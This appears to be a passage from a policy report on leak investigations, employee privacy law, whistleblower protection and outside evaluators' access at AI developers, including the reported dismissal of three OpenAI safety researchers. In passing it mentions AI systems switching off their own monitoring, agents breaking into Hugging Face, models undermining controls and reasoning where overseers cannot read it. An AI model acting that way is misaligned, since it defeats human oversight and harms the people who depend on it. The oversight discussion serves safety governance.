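| Questions that wait until morning | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers on private apps | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| Private answers that contain a secret | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Answers the laboratory can check later | 0 | 180 | 0 |

The ban does worst here, although it looks like the strictest rule. The result depends mainly on how many people obey it. If fewer than a third of the answers went to private phones, the ban would expose fewer secrets than permitted private messaging. To do better than the recorded tool, it would have to keep that share below one in ten, and more than 180 questions a year would then wait until morning. A laboratory with an extremely sensitive project might accept that delay, but it should tell the testers to plan for it.

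The recorded tool keeps its advantage only if it is ready on the first night. The laboratory should create the guest accounts when it signs the testing agreement, because a week's wait for access is what led people in the energy company's survey to choose the mailing list. One team member should be on call each night with a managed phone that has the tool installed, so nobody has to find a laptop. Guests, like all the laboratory's outside testers, should log in only from approved devices.

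The laboratory should keep the 180 recorded conversations in its separate message archive and delete them a fixed time after each evaluation ends, unless an investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep them longer. Testers should know that the tool records what they write, and should remain free to report dangers through other channels where the law protects such reports.

The team should still be allowed to use private apps for messages such as "I'm running ten minutes late" or "please check the tool". People would break a rule against those messages every day without harm, and would then find it easier to break the rule when the message is about the model.

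## Investigating a suspected leak

If a developer lets staff use private apps for small talk, an investigator will find private chats on almost every phone, whether or not its owner leaked anything. This becomes a problem when a newspaper publishes a claim about an unreleased model and an executive wants to know who the source was. Investigators should follow a fixed order: confirm that the information is real and confidential, list who had it, compare access logs, interview people, examine devices and then decide. The later steps intrude more on staff, so investigators should stop once they have an answer or no longer have good grounds to continue.

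### From a news story to a list of names

Investigators should first break the story into separate claims and check each against the company's own documents. Some claims may already be public, and others may be wrong. Errors can help identify the source. If a story gives a test score of 71 and the final document gives 74, an early draft with the lower number points to the people who read that draft.

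Investigators should also look for a cause that involves no disloyal employee, such as a public file, a stolen login or a supplier's badly protected software. Publishing mistakes and break-ins have caused more of the known 2026 leaks at OpenAI and Anthropic than conversations with reporters have. On the first day, the company should suspend automatic deletion of the relevant logs and work messages.

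Nobody who knew the secret should run the inquiry. This usually excludes the executives who most want the leak solved. If the story made a project look bad, the research director in charge of it should certainly not choose which of the project's critics to question.

To work out who knew a secret, investigators need to start with the compartment's membership list and add anyone who could read the code, the chat channel or a meeting transcript, along with contractors, outside testers and board members. Suppose a story about the hypothetical laboratory of 3,000 people contains two secrets. Ninety people knew the first, 60 knew the second and 15 knew both. Questioning just the 15 makes sense only if the reporter had a single source. Reporters often look for a second source before they publish, and if a different person supplied each secret, both sources could be among the 120 people who knew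 only one.

Access logs show which accounts opened a document and when. Most people open documents for their work, so investigators should look for a change of habit, such as an engineer who had never read a launch plan opening six in a week. The person using an account may not be its owner. At TSMC, an engineer had borrowed a colleague's password, so the log showed the colleague's account. Someone who only heard the secret in a meeting won't appear in the log.

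### Marked copies

Marked copies, in which each reader gets slightly different wording, work better for a small group with access than across a large company. A short quotation contains few of the altered words, and fewer are needed to tell a small group's copies apart. Five places with a choice of two words each give 32 versions, which is enough for 25 readers. If every paragraph repeats a copy's pattern of five choices, any paragraph published in full identifies that copy.

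However, an editor at the newspaper may change a marked word and make one reader's copy look like another's. The author can guard against this by using nine choices per paragraph and picking 32 versions that differ from one another in at least three places. After one change, the printed text differs from the right version in one place and from every other version in at least two. But nine substitutions in a paragraph are hard to make without changing its meaning or making it read oddly.

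Unlike searches of staff messages, marked copies don't require anyone to read private correspondence. But they don't help if the reporter paraphrases. Even an exact match identifies only the copy, and its owner may have left it on a printer or lost control of an account. Investigators should treat a match as a reason to talk to the owner, who may be able to explain it.

### Searching staff messages with AI

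According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security staff look for leakers by giving a news article to a custom ChatGPT that can read internal documents, Slack messages and email. The tool suggests files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The story comes from Palazzolo's *Source* in The Information, which also reports that the tool compares articles with access logs. Both reports rely on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. OpenAI had already advertised in early 2024 for an investigator to detect insider threats by "correlating data from various sources", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*.

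A tool like this could list the people with access in minutes. It might also clear people, for example by finding a forgotten transcript that 200 others could read. But it can search only written records, so the people who write most about a subject will probably come up most often. An employee who objected to a design in ten Slack threads could look more suspicious than a manager who heard about it once and told a reporter in person.

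In the summer of 2026, Mikita Balesni, an OpenAI safety researcher, posted a link to a proposal against less readable models in a Slack channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. A search for the subject of The Information's Astra story could easily have turned up his name. Nobody has said publicly that OpenAI used the tool in that investigation.

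A developer can reduce this bias by having the tool return documents first and withhold the names of their readers. Investigators would open each document to check that it contains the published fact, then ask a second person to approve releasing the names. The tool should also record every search, because anyone who can use it freely can read the whole company's correspondence.

### Interviews and devices

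Investigators should first interview people who can explain how the information circulated. When they interview someone they suspect, they should describe the suspected act and show the person the relevant records. An employee who is told only that she has "broken trust" may not know which conversation is at issue, so she can't point out that her manager approved it.

Investigators should examine managed laptops and approved channels before anyone's personal phone. If they still need messages from a personal phone, they should ask only for those exchanged with a particular person between particular dates, because the phone also contains medical appointments, family arguments and messages from friends unconnected to the company.

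### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 September 2026, The Information published a story about the technique behind Astra. Within weeks, OpenAI announced internally that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and had openly argued for it. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had written on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

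OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, Hindustan Times reports. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see Signal chats with him. They saw on the phones that some of the three had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building, according to a post by Korbak reported in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

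Two of the researchers had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and says he wrote to Greenblatt on both the company's Slack and Signal. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss a proposal on readable models with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. The existence of the chats is therefore weak evidence of a leak. Their contents might have settled the matter, but at least some had been deleted by a disappearing-messages setting.

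The table gives the reasons that the researchers say they heard, with their replies.

| Researcher | Reason given, according to the researcher | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
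| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had received access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages. A company spokeswoman said Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong.

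Bell's *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'* reports that OpenAI's first statement accused the three researchers it fired of violating policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. The company also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI later told NPR that each had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the firings and said they had valued the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas.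 They would not give details because they generally keep employment matters private, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they were not The Information's source and don't know who was. They add that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to unreadable designs. Greenblatt told the Wall Street Journal he had not leaked confidential information to The Information and never gives such information to reporters.

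In its published statements, OpenAI doesn't accuse any of the three of talking to The Information. The company has not revealed what information they allegedly mishandled, who received it or which written rule they broke. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI identified the article's source, or whether it examined other employees' phones and, if so, what it found. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumour inside the company about a board-level memo, but say nobody put this allegation to them.

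On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the case to drop METR, has not come true so far. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR is among the outside assessors with which OpenAI has since signed agreements.

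The public evidence doesn't show which side is right. The researchers have given an account that OpenAI could contradict in detail but has chosen not to, which counts somewhat in their favour. But they decided what to put in their letter, and a company may have legal reasons for not publishing its evidence against former staff. thezvi accepts the point about legal reasons but thinks OpenAI's record justifies suspicion. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni wrote that part of him wished the cause were only a badly run investigation, along with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

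OpenAI's procedure is open to criticism even if its undisclosed evidence is strong. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only orally and did not tell him what he had allegedly said to METR or when. Without those details, an innocent person could not rebut the accusation, and a guilty person could deny it without having to explain a particular message or date.

### The law on personal phones

In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, section 980 of the Labor Code generally bars employers from asking staff for passwords to personal social media, making them open it in front of a manager or making them hand over its contents. The law's definition of social media includes text messages, instant messages and email, so it very probably covers Signal chats.

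An exception for investigations lets the employer ask an employee to reveal personal content that it reasonably believes is relevant to an allegation of misconduct or lawbreaking. The employer may use the content only for that investigation or a related proceeding. The exception could cover a request for chats with one named person if the company had good reason to link that person to a leak. It is less likely to cover a general search of a phone. Lawyers could also argue over whether it covers a demand for a password, because it refers only to content.

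Consent protects employees less than it might seem to. Most people in California work "at will", so an employer can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. Section 980 forbids an employer to punish someone for refusing an unlawful request, but not for refusing a lawful one. An employee who has to decide on the spot can't easily tell which kind she has received. She can also rely on California's constitutional right to privacy, which applies to private companies, but a court would weigh the intrusion against the employer's reasons, probably long after she lost her job.

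German law gives employees more protection. Under the Federal Data Protection Act, a court considers an employee's dependence on her employer when deciding whether she consented freely. It might therefore give little weight to consent given in a room with two security officers. To investigate a crime without consent, the employer needs documented facts that support a suspicion against her, and the search must be necessary and proportionate. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice cast doubt on part of the act's rules for employees, but the EU's general data protection law also requires a search to be necessary and have a legal basis.

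German courts have allowed employers to investigate serious breaches of duty that are not crimes, but not to search just in case they find something. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer use keylogger records from a web developer's work computer as evidence, because the employer had no concrete suspicion when it installed the keylogger. A personal phone would deserve at least as much protection.

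A German employer can dismiss an employee on strong suspicion alone, but must first tell her what it suspects and hear her answer. If staff have elected a works council, the employer must consult it before any dismissal and get its agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff, which would very likely include an AI search of their messages. An employee dismissed without notice can demand the reason in writing. Korbak says he never received a written reason.

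### Why most suspects are innocent

Suppose a developer has 4,000 staff, of whom four are leakers, and uses a test that flags 90% of leakers and 1% of everyone else. On average, the test flags 3.6 leakers and about 40 innocent people, so only about 8% of the roughly 44 people flagged are leakers. A manager who hears that the test clears 99% of innocent staff may miss this and assume that anyone it flags is almost certainly guilty.

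Private messaging is a much worse test for leaking, because many more than 1% of honest employees use it. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The table uses invented rates to show that such messages are weak evidence of leaking, even if every leaker uses them.

| Sign and group | Leakers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are leakers |
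|---|---|---|---|
| The test above, all 4,000 staff | 3.6 | 40 | 8% |
| Disappearing messages, used by 30% of innocent staff, all 4,000 staff | 4 | 1,199 | 0.3% |
| The same sign, among 40 people who knew the secret, one of whom leaked it | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| The same, but 80% of the innocent people use disappearing messages | 1 | 31 | 3% |

The last row may be closest to a team of safety researchers who take precautions against spies. Before looking at any phones, the investigators would give each of the 40 people a 2.5% chance of being the leaker, and finding disappearing messages on someone's phone should raise that to only about 3%. To know which row applies, they would have to find out how many people outside the group of suspects use the same setting, which they could do with an anonymous survey, without searching anyone's phone.

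A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the developer applied another test of the same quality to the 44 people, 3.2 leakers and 0.4 innocent people would remain on average, so almost nine in ten of those remaining would be leakers. But an access log and an AI search of the same log are largely one piece of evidence, because both would flag an innocent researcher simply for working on the leaked project.

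Investigators can learn more from when an employee turned on disappearing messages than from the fact that she uses them. If she had used them for three years, that would tell investigators almost nothing. If she turned them on an hour after the company ordered staff to preserve their messages, that would be a stronger sign that she leaked, although she might have been protecting a friend or hiding an embarrassing joke. Either way, the developer can penalize a breach of its messaging policy as it would for anyone else, without treating the breach as proof of a leak.

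### Making the decision

Before a developer dismisses anyone for leaking, its investigators should be able to write down what information got out, who passed it on and how they know. Someone outside the investigation should then read the evidence and the employee's reply, and look for an innocent explanation. If the investigators can't show who leaked, they should say so and leave the case open. The company can still send the next plan to fewer people and mark each person's copy.

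Companies seldom publish enough about their decisions on suspected leaks for outsiders to judge them. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, but it was not clear what information they were accused of leaking, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the company did tell him which act he was dismissed for. In February 2025 Meta told The Verge that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. The number suggests that Meta was willing to act, but does not show how strong its evidence was in each case.

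In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which is supposed to keep model weights and other secrets inside the company. OpenAI said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew, according to Zafar's summary of a report by The Information (*OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*). No public evidence connects the dismissals with how OpenAI handled the Astra investigation a year later. But a developer that replaces its investigators should give the new ones access to its old cases, including those in which the first suspect turned out to be innocent.

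## Keeping lawful disclosure and outside safety research possible

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. During such a period, hardly anyone outside a developer can notice that a model is dangerous, so a warning has to come from an employee. Many controls that stop leaks would also stop that warning. Data-loss prevention blocks a test report addressed to California's Attorney General as readily as one addressed to a rival. A phone-free room prevents an engineer from photographing evidence, and a marked copy of a document would identify her just as it would identify a newspaper's source.

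A warning and a leak can contain the same facts, so a policy has to distinguish them mainly by recipient. Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical laboratory of 3,000 people writes, "The new model switched off its own monitoring twice last week." The message is probably a lawful report if she sends it to the Attorney General, and ordinary work if she sends it to a tester the laboratory has appointed. It is a leak if she sends it to a friend at a rival company, and usually also if she sends it to a reporter.

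### Who may report what

Three sets of rules matter most to AI developers in the United States and Europe.

| Rule | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem |
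| US securities Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Staff, former staff, applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, or a national or EU authority; the public only in limited circumstances |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They may not punish a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic risk, or use a contract or policy to prevent such a report. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers with annual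 revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The act's main weakness is its narrow definition of a covered employee. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities is covered, but a press officer or an engineer who maintains the company's chat system probably isn't, even if they see the same evidence. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, but it doesn't help much if the danger doesn't involve one.

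Attorney General Rob Bonta, who receives these reports, is currently OpenAI's opponent in court. California sued the company in November 2026, and ITPro reports that Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An OpenAI employee who writes to him now keeps her protection, but she would be wise to see a lawyer first.

Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to both private and public companies. Telling investors that a dangerous model passed a safety test it had failed might be a securities violation, but the danger alone is not.

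The EU directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, runs an anonymous reporting tool. The directive protects far more kinds of people than SB 53 does. It is less certain whether a researcher in San Francisco who reported to the AI Office could rely on the directive in an American court.

Trade secret law hinders lawful reports less than employees may fear. Since 2016, US federal law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. The EU directive gives similar protection to those who meet its conditions. An engineer can therefore describe a model's architecture to an authority if the report requires it. Copying the whole design archive to support a report about one test is much riskier.

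Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a serious danger to public safety, even if no law has been broken, and those who report security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology. The bill had not passed by January 2026, so anyone drafting a policy would need to check its status before relying on it.

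Outside safety researchers do not count as authorities under any of these rules, so staff may normally talk to METR or Redwood Research only as far as their employer allows.

### OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to contractors and interns as well as employees. Staff may report to outside authorities, including the SEC, Congress and the California Attorney General, at any time without telling the company first. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who do so in good faith. Staff may also use the company's Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI says it cannot trace a person from the line's metadata.

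In the same policy, OpenAI's examples of misconduct that it wants staff to report include using "non-approved communication channels", creating or using alternative channels without permission, and disclosing confidential information to third parties, "including media leaks". OpenAI also lists taking documents out of the company's systems, "unless protected by law". The entries on channels and disclosure have no such exception.

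On a fair reading, the section on outside authorities overrides the list, so an employee who called the Attorney General on her own phone would not break the policy. But a worried employee may read the list first, or hear about the list from a manager who has forgotten the later section. OpenAI could fix this by repeating the exception beside each entry it affects.

OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. A report of misconduct can lead to a formal investigation, with an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. When somebody escalates a safety concern, the compliance team reviews whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The team may pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the company has already made its choice.

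That is reasonable for many disagreements, since a researcher who loses an argument about a training method has not necessarily uncovered wrongdoing. It is less reassuring to someone who thinks the company knew all the facts and still made a dangerous decision. She would have to go to an outside authority and judge whether her concern met its legal test.

OpenAI's staff may report misconduct to Global Security Investigations, among other channels. According to Mint, the same team questioned the three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case, but an employee may not want to rely on that check.

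When OpenAI (2026) published the policy, it explained that it still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, because the technology is important to US national security. It makes an exception for protected disclosures. This is considerably better than its exit agreements of two years earlier. Willison, a software developer, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen one of them. It barred departing staff from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed, and those who refused to sign could lose shares worth millions of dollars. After this became public in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares or enforce the ban on criticism.

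Anthropic began with the narrower question of how staff could report breaches of its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, it promised an anonymous way to report breaches, and a route to the board for reports about the officer in charge of the framework. It also promised that no agreement with staff would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that a non-disparagement clause existed.

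These promises are useful because Google DeepMind's clause and OpenAI's old agreements would both have broken them. However, they don't permit anyone to reveal an architecture, and a breach of the framework covers fewer problems than OpenAI's definition of a safety concern. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment by any leading developer, but xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies at the time.

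### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI's April 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future models, shows how hard it is to follow a confidentiality rule that doesn't list the topics it covers. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said that after a security incident he sent some board members a memo arguing that the company protected its secrets badly against foreign states. He said that managers were displeased and that the company later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

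He said the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had checked for sensitive material before sharing it with three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what was confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because the company had already announced a four-year safety programme with a similar timeline.

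Aschenbrenner also said that the company objected to his policy conversations with outsiders, including a think tank. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi relays Aschenbrenner's claim that such conversations were normal at OpenAI, and argues that if the account is true and complete, the leaking allegation was at best a pretext, since a team had read all of Aschenbrenner's communications and found nothing worse.

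An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they did not lead to his departure. She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including his description of its security.

Both sides could be partly right. A planning date might be confidential even if outsiders could have guessed it, and a manager who was already annoyed about a memo might take a small breach more seriously. Nobody outside has seen the document. But if OpenAI had told staff in advance whether they could discuss planning dates with outside researchers, the two sides would have had much less to argue about.

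### How outside researchers get access

Until recently, most evaluators tested a model from outside the company under a confidentiality agreement. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since let evaluators work inside the companies, on different terms.

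Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR on 15 October. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architectures.

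Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI ran a smaller first experiment from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how well the company monitors its AI agents. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them, and they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators also could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

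On 16 November, OpenAI announced a larger programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

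| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 6 people | 2 people, for three weeks | 6 people, for four months |
| Talking to staff | Encouraged, except on excluded subjects | Some technical staff | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before a serious conversation with anyone else |
| Publication | No veto over findings | Broad summary only | Two reports |
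| Redactions | Narrow categories | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| May the evaluator disclose that redactions exist? | Yes, and may dispute them | No | Yes, and may explain their effect |

Apollo's rule on conversations is the one most likely to stop an employee from giving a warning. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches an assessor, she can expect OpenAI to hear about it before she has explained the problem. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who also objects that assessors can't read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

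Apollo also can't publish something it learned in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a condition quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would need a log or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting this. The condition protects OpenAI from published gossip. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

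thezvi concludes that the programme is worth having but falls well short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. That seems right. A list of approved contacts is a normal security measure, but few employees have to work from one.

Staff may also avoid conversations that the rules permit. The dismissed researchers say former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, but this claim is second-hand and comes from one side of a dispute. Mint reports that Korbak wants developers to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, a sensible request whoever is right in the dispute.

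### Should outsiders see architectures?

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has worried about outsiders seeing its intellectual property. The best argument for keeping architectures from them is about safety as well as money. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made it in November after METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had redacted much of the explanation for the speedup. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argues that revealing the causes could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and so worsen the risks METR worries about.

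If a new architecture makes a model more powerful but harder to monitor, publishing the design could lead several rivals to copy it, and the developer couldn't recall it afterwards.

Each outsider who has confidential information is also another target for attackers. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. It also works with rival developers, so its staff could unintentionally pass ideas between them.

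Evaluators can reduce this risk with the same kinds of controls that developers use. METR (2026) said in February that its staff use a codename for each unreleased model, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. For each evaluation, METR also makes a private copy of its code that only the people working on that evaluation can open.

The argument for letting outsiders see architectures is that some risks depend on the design. Behavioural tests can give clues, but a model may behave well in every test while doing its most important reasoning where nobody can read it. If developers agree not to build such models, as the dismissed OpenAI researchers proposed, someone independent has to check that they comply.

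An outsider would need to look for how many steps of computation a model can do in sequence before it writes something people can read. As a simplified example, suppose a model has 100 layers and passes each piece of text through them once. It can do at most 100 steps in sequence before it writes its next word. If a new design sends the signal through the same layers eight times, the model can do 800. An evaluator who sees only the answers can't easily tell the two designs apart.

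The evaluator wouldn't have to publish the design, though. The developers could agree on a limit of, say, 300 steps, and the evaluator could look at the code and report only whether the model stays below it. A rival would learn very little from one yes or no, but the number of questions has to stay small because ten answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities.

This would still require the developer to trust at least one outsider with the secret. A reasonable compromise is to let two named reviewers study the architecture in a phone-free room, on the developer's machine, and take away only the agreed answers. They could also agree to wait before working for a rival. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes cooling-off periods in its protocols for assessors.

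Two reviewers are much less likely to leak a design than a whole evaluation team. An exclusion with no exceptions means the public has to take the developer's word on whether its models remain readable, which is unreasonable when the developer has a financial interest in the answer.

Evaluators should at least be able to describe how redactions limit what they can report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a good example. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't check all the evidence for that, but they know that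 an informed outsider disagrees with the company on this point, and roughly why.

### A rule for the hypothetical laboratory

The laboratory of 3,000 people could put its rule on outside safety research on two pages. The rule would begin with a list, for each evaluation, of the outside researchers and the staff who may answer their questions without asking permission. Anyone else could ask a duty officer to be added to the list, and the officer would have to decide within a day.

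The next part would list which subjects staff could discuss. They could discuss the model's behaviour, test results, safety incidents and failures of monitoring, but would ask before discussing training data or the amount of computing. They could discuss architecture only with the two reviewers, and could not share weights at all. If a question fell outside the list, the duty officer would answer it in writing, so nobody would later have to guess what a manager had allowed. The evaluators could publish how many questions the laboratory had refused.

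Staff and evaluators would use the recorded tool with guest accounts. The record would also let an honest employee show later what she had written. But staff won't use the tool to say that their own manager is hiding something, so the evaluators should also hold private interviews, as METR proposed to developers in October. If they interviewed only people with complaints, the laboratory could work out who had complained. The evaluators could instead draw 20 names at random from the 440 people in the middle tier, add anyone who had contacted them privately, and invite the whole group without saying who had been chosen at random. They would treat what they heard as a lead to check and would not publish anyone's words without permission.

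The laboratory must not monitor lawful reports to authorities. An anonymous hotline isn't enough, because an employee who opens it on a managed laptop may leave a record in the laboratory's logs, even if the company that runs the hotline keeps none. The policy should tell staff to make reports from their own devices, away from the office, and give contact details for the authorities that can receive them. The laboratory could also pay for a few hours with an independent lawyer of the employee's choice, without learning who used the offer or why.

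A matching rule should bar investigators from searching for contact with an authority and from using marked copies to find out who reported to one. If they come across a message to or from an authority while looking for something else, they should stop reading and pass it to an outside lawyer who has no part in the leak inquiry.

This protection would not help a leaker much, though security staff may worry that it would. An employee who sends a design to a rival doesn't make that lawful by sending a copy to the Attorney General, and the laboratory can still investigate the message to the rival. The private route also doesn't give a spy any new way to get secrets out, because everyone in the laboratory already has a phone at home.

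## Measuring whether the rules work

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory of 3,000 people discovers six leaks in one year, introduces its phone and messaging rules, and discovers three the next year. The drop is only weak evidence that the rules halved leaks, though they may have. Leaks could also have fallen by chance, or moved to a route where the laboratory doesn't notice them.

Few employers know how to tell whether their rules work. For *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022), the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a US trade association, informally surveyed people who work on such programmes. Only 32% said they could determine how effective theirs was. Greitzer and Ferryman (2013), in *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools*, found no standard way to measure success, partly because an employer doesn't know how many malicious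 insiders it has.

Many employers therefore measure what is easy. *From Compliance to Impact* (2023), a case study of a security training programme, notes that organisations tend to track how many people finish a course when they should look for changes in behaviour. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes questions for evaluating an insider risk programme in its *Insider Risk Management Program Evaluation (IRMPE) Question Set and Guidance* (2022), and Thiergart and colleagues mention self-assessments in their draft standard for AI developers. A self-assessment can confirm that the lockers exist and that staff have read the policy, but leaks can continue anyway.

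### Six leaks, then three

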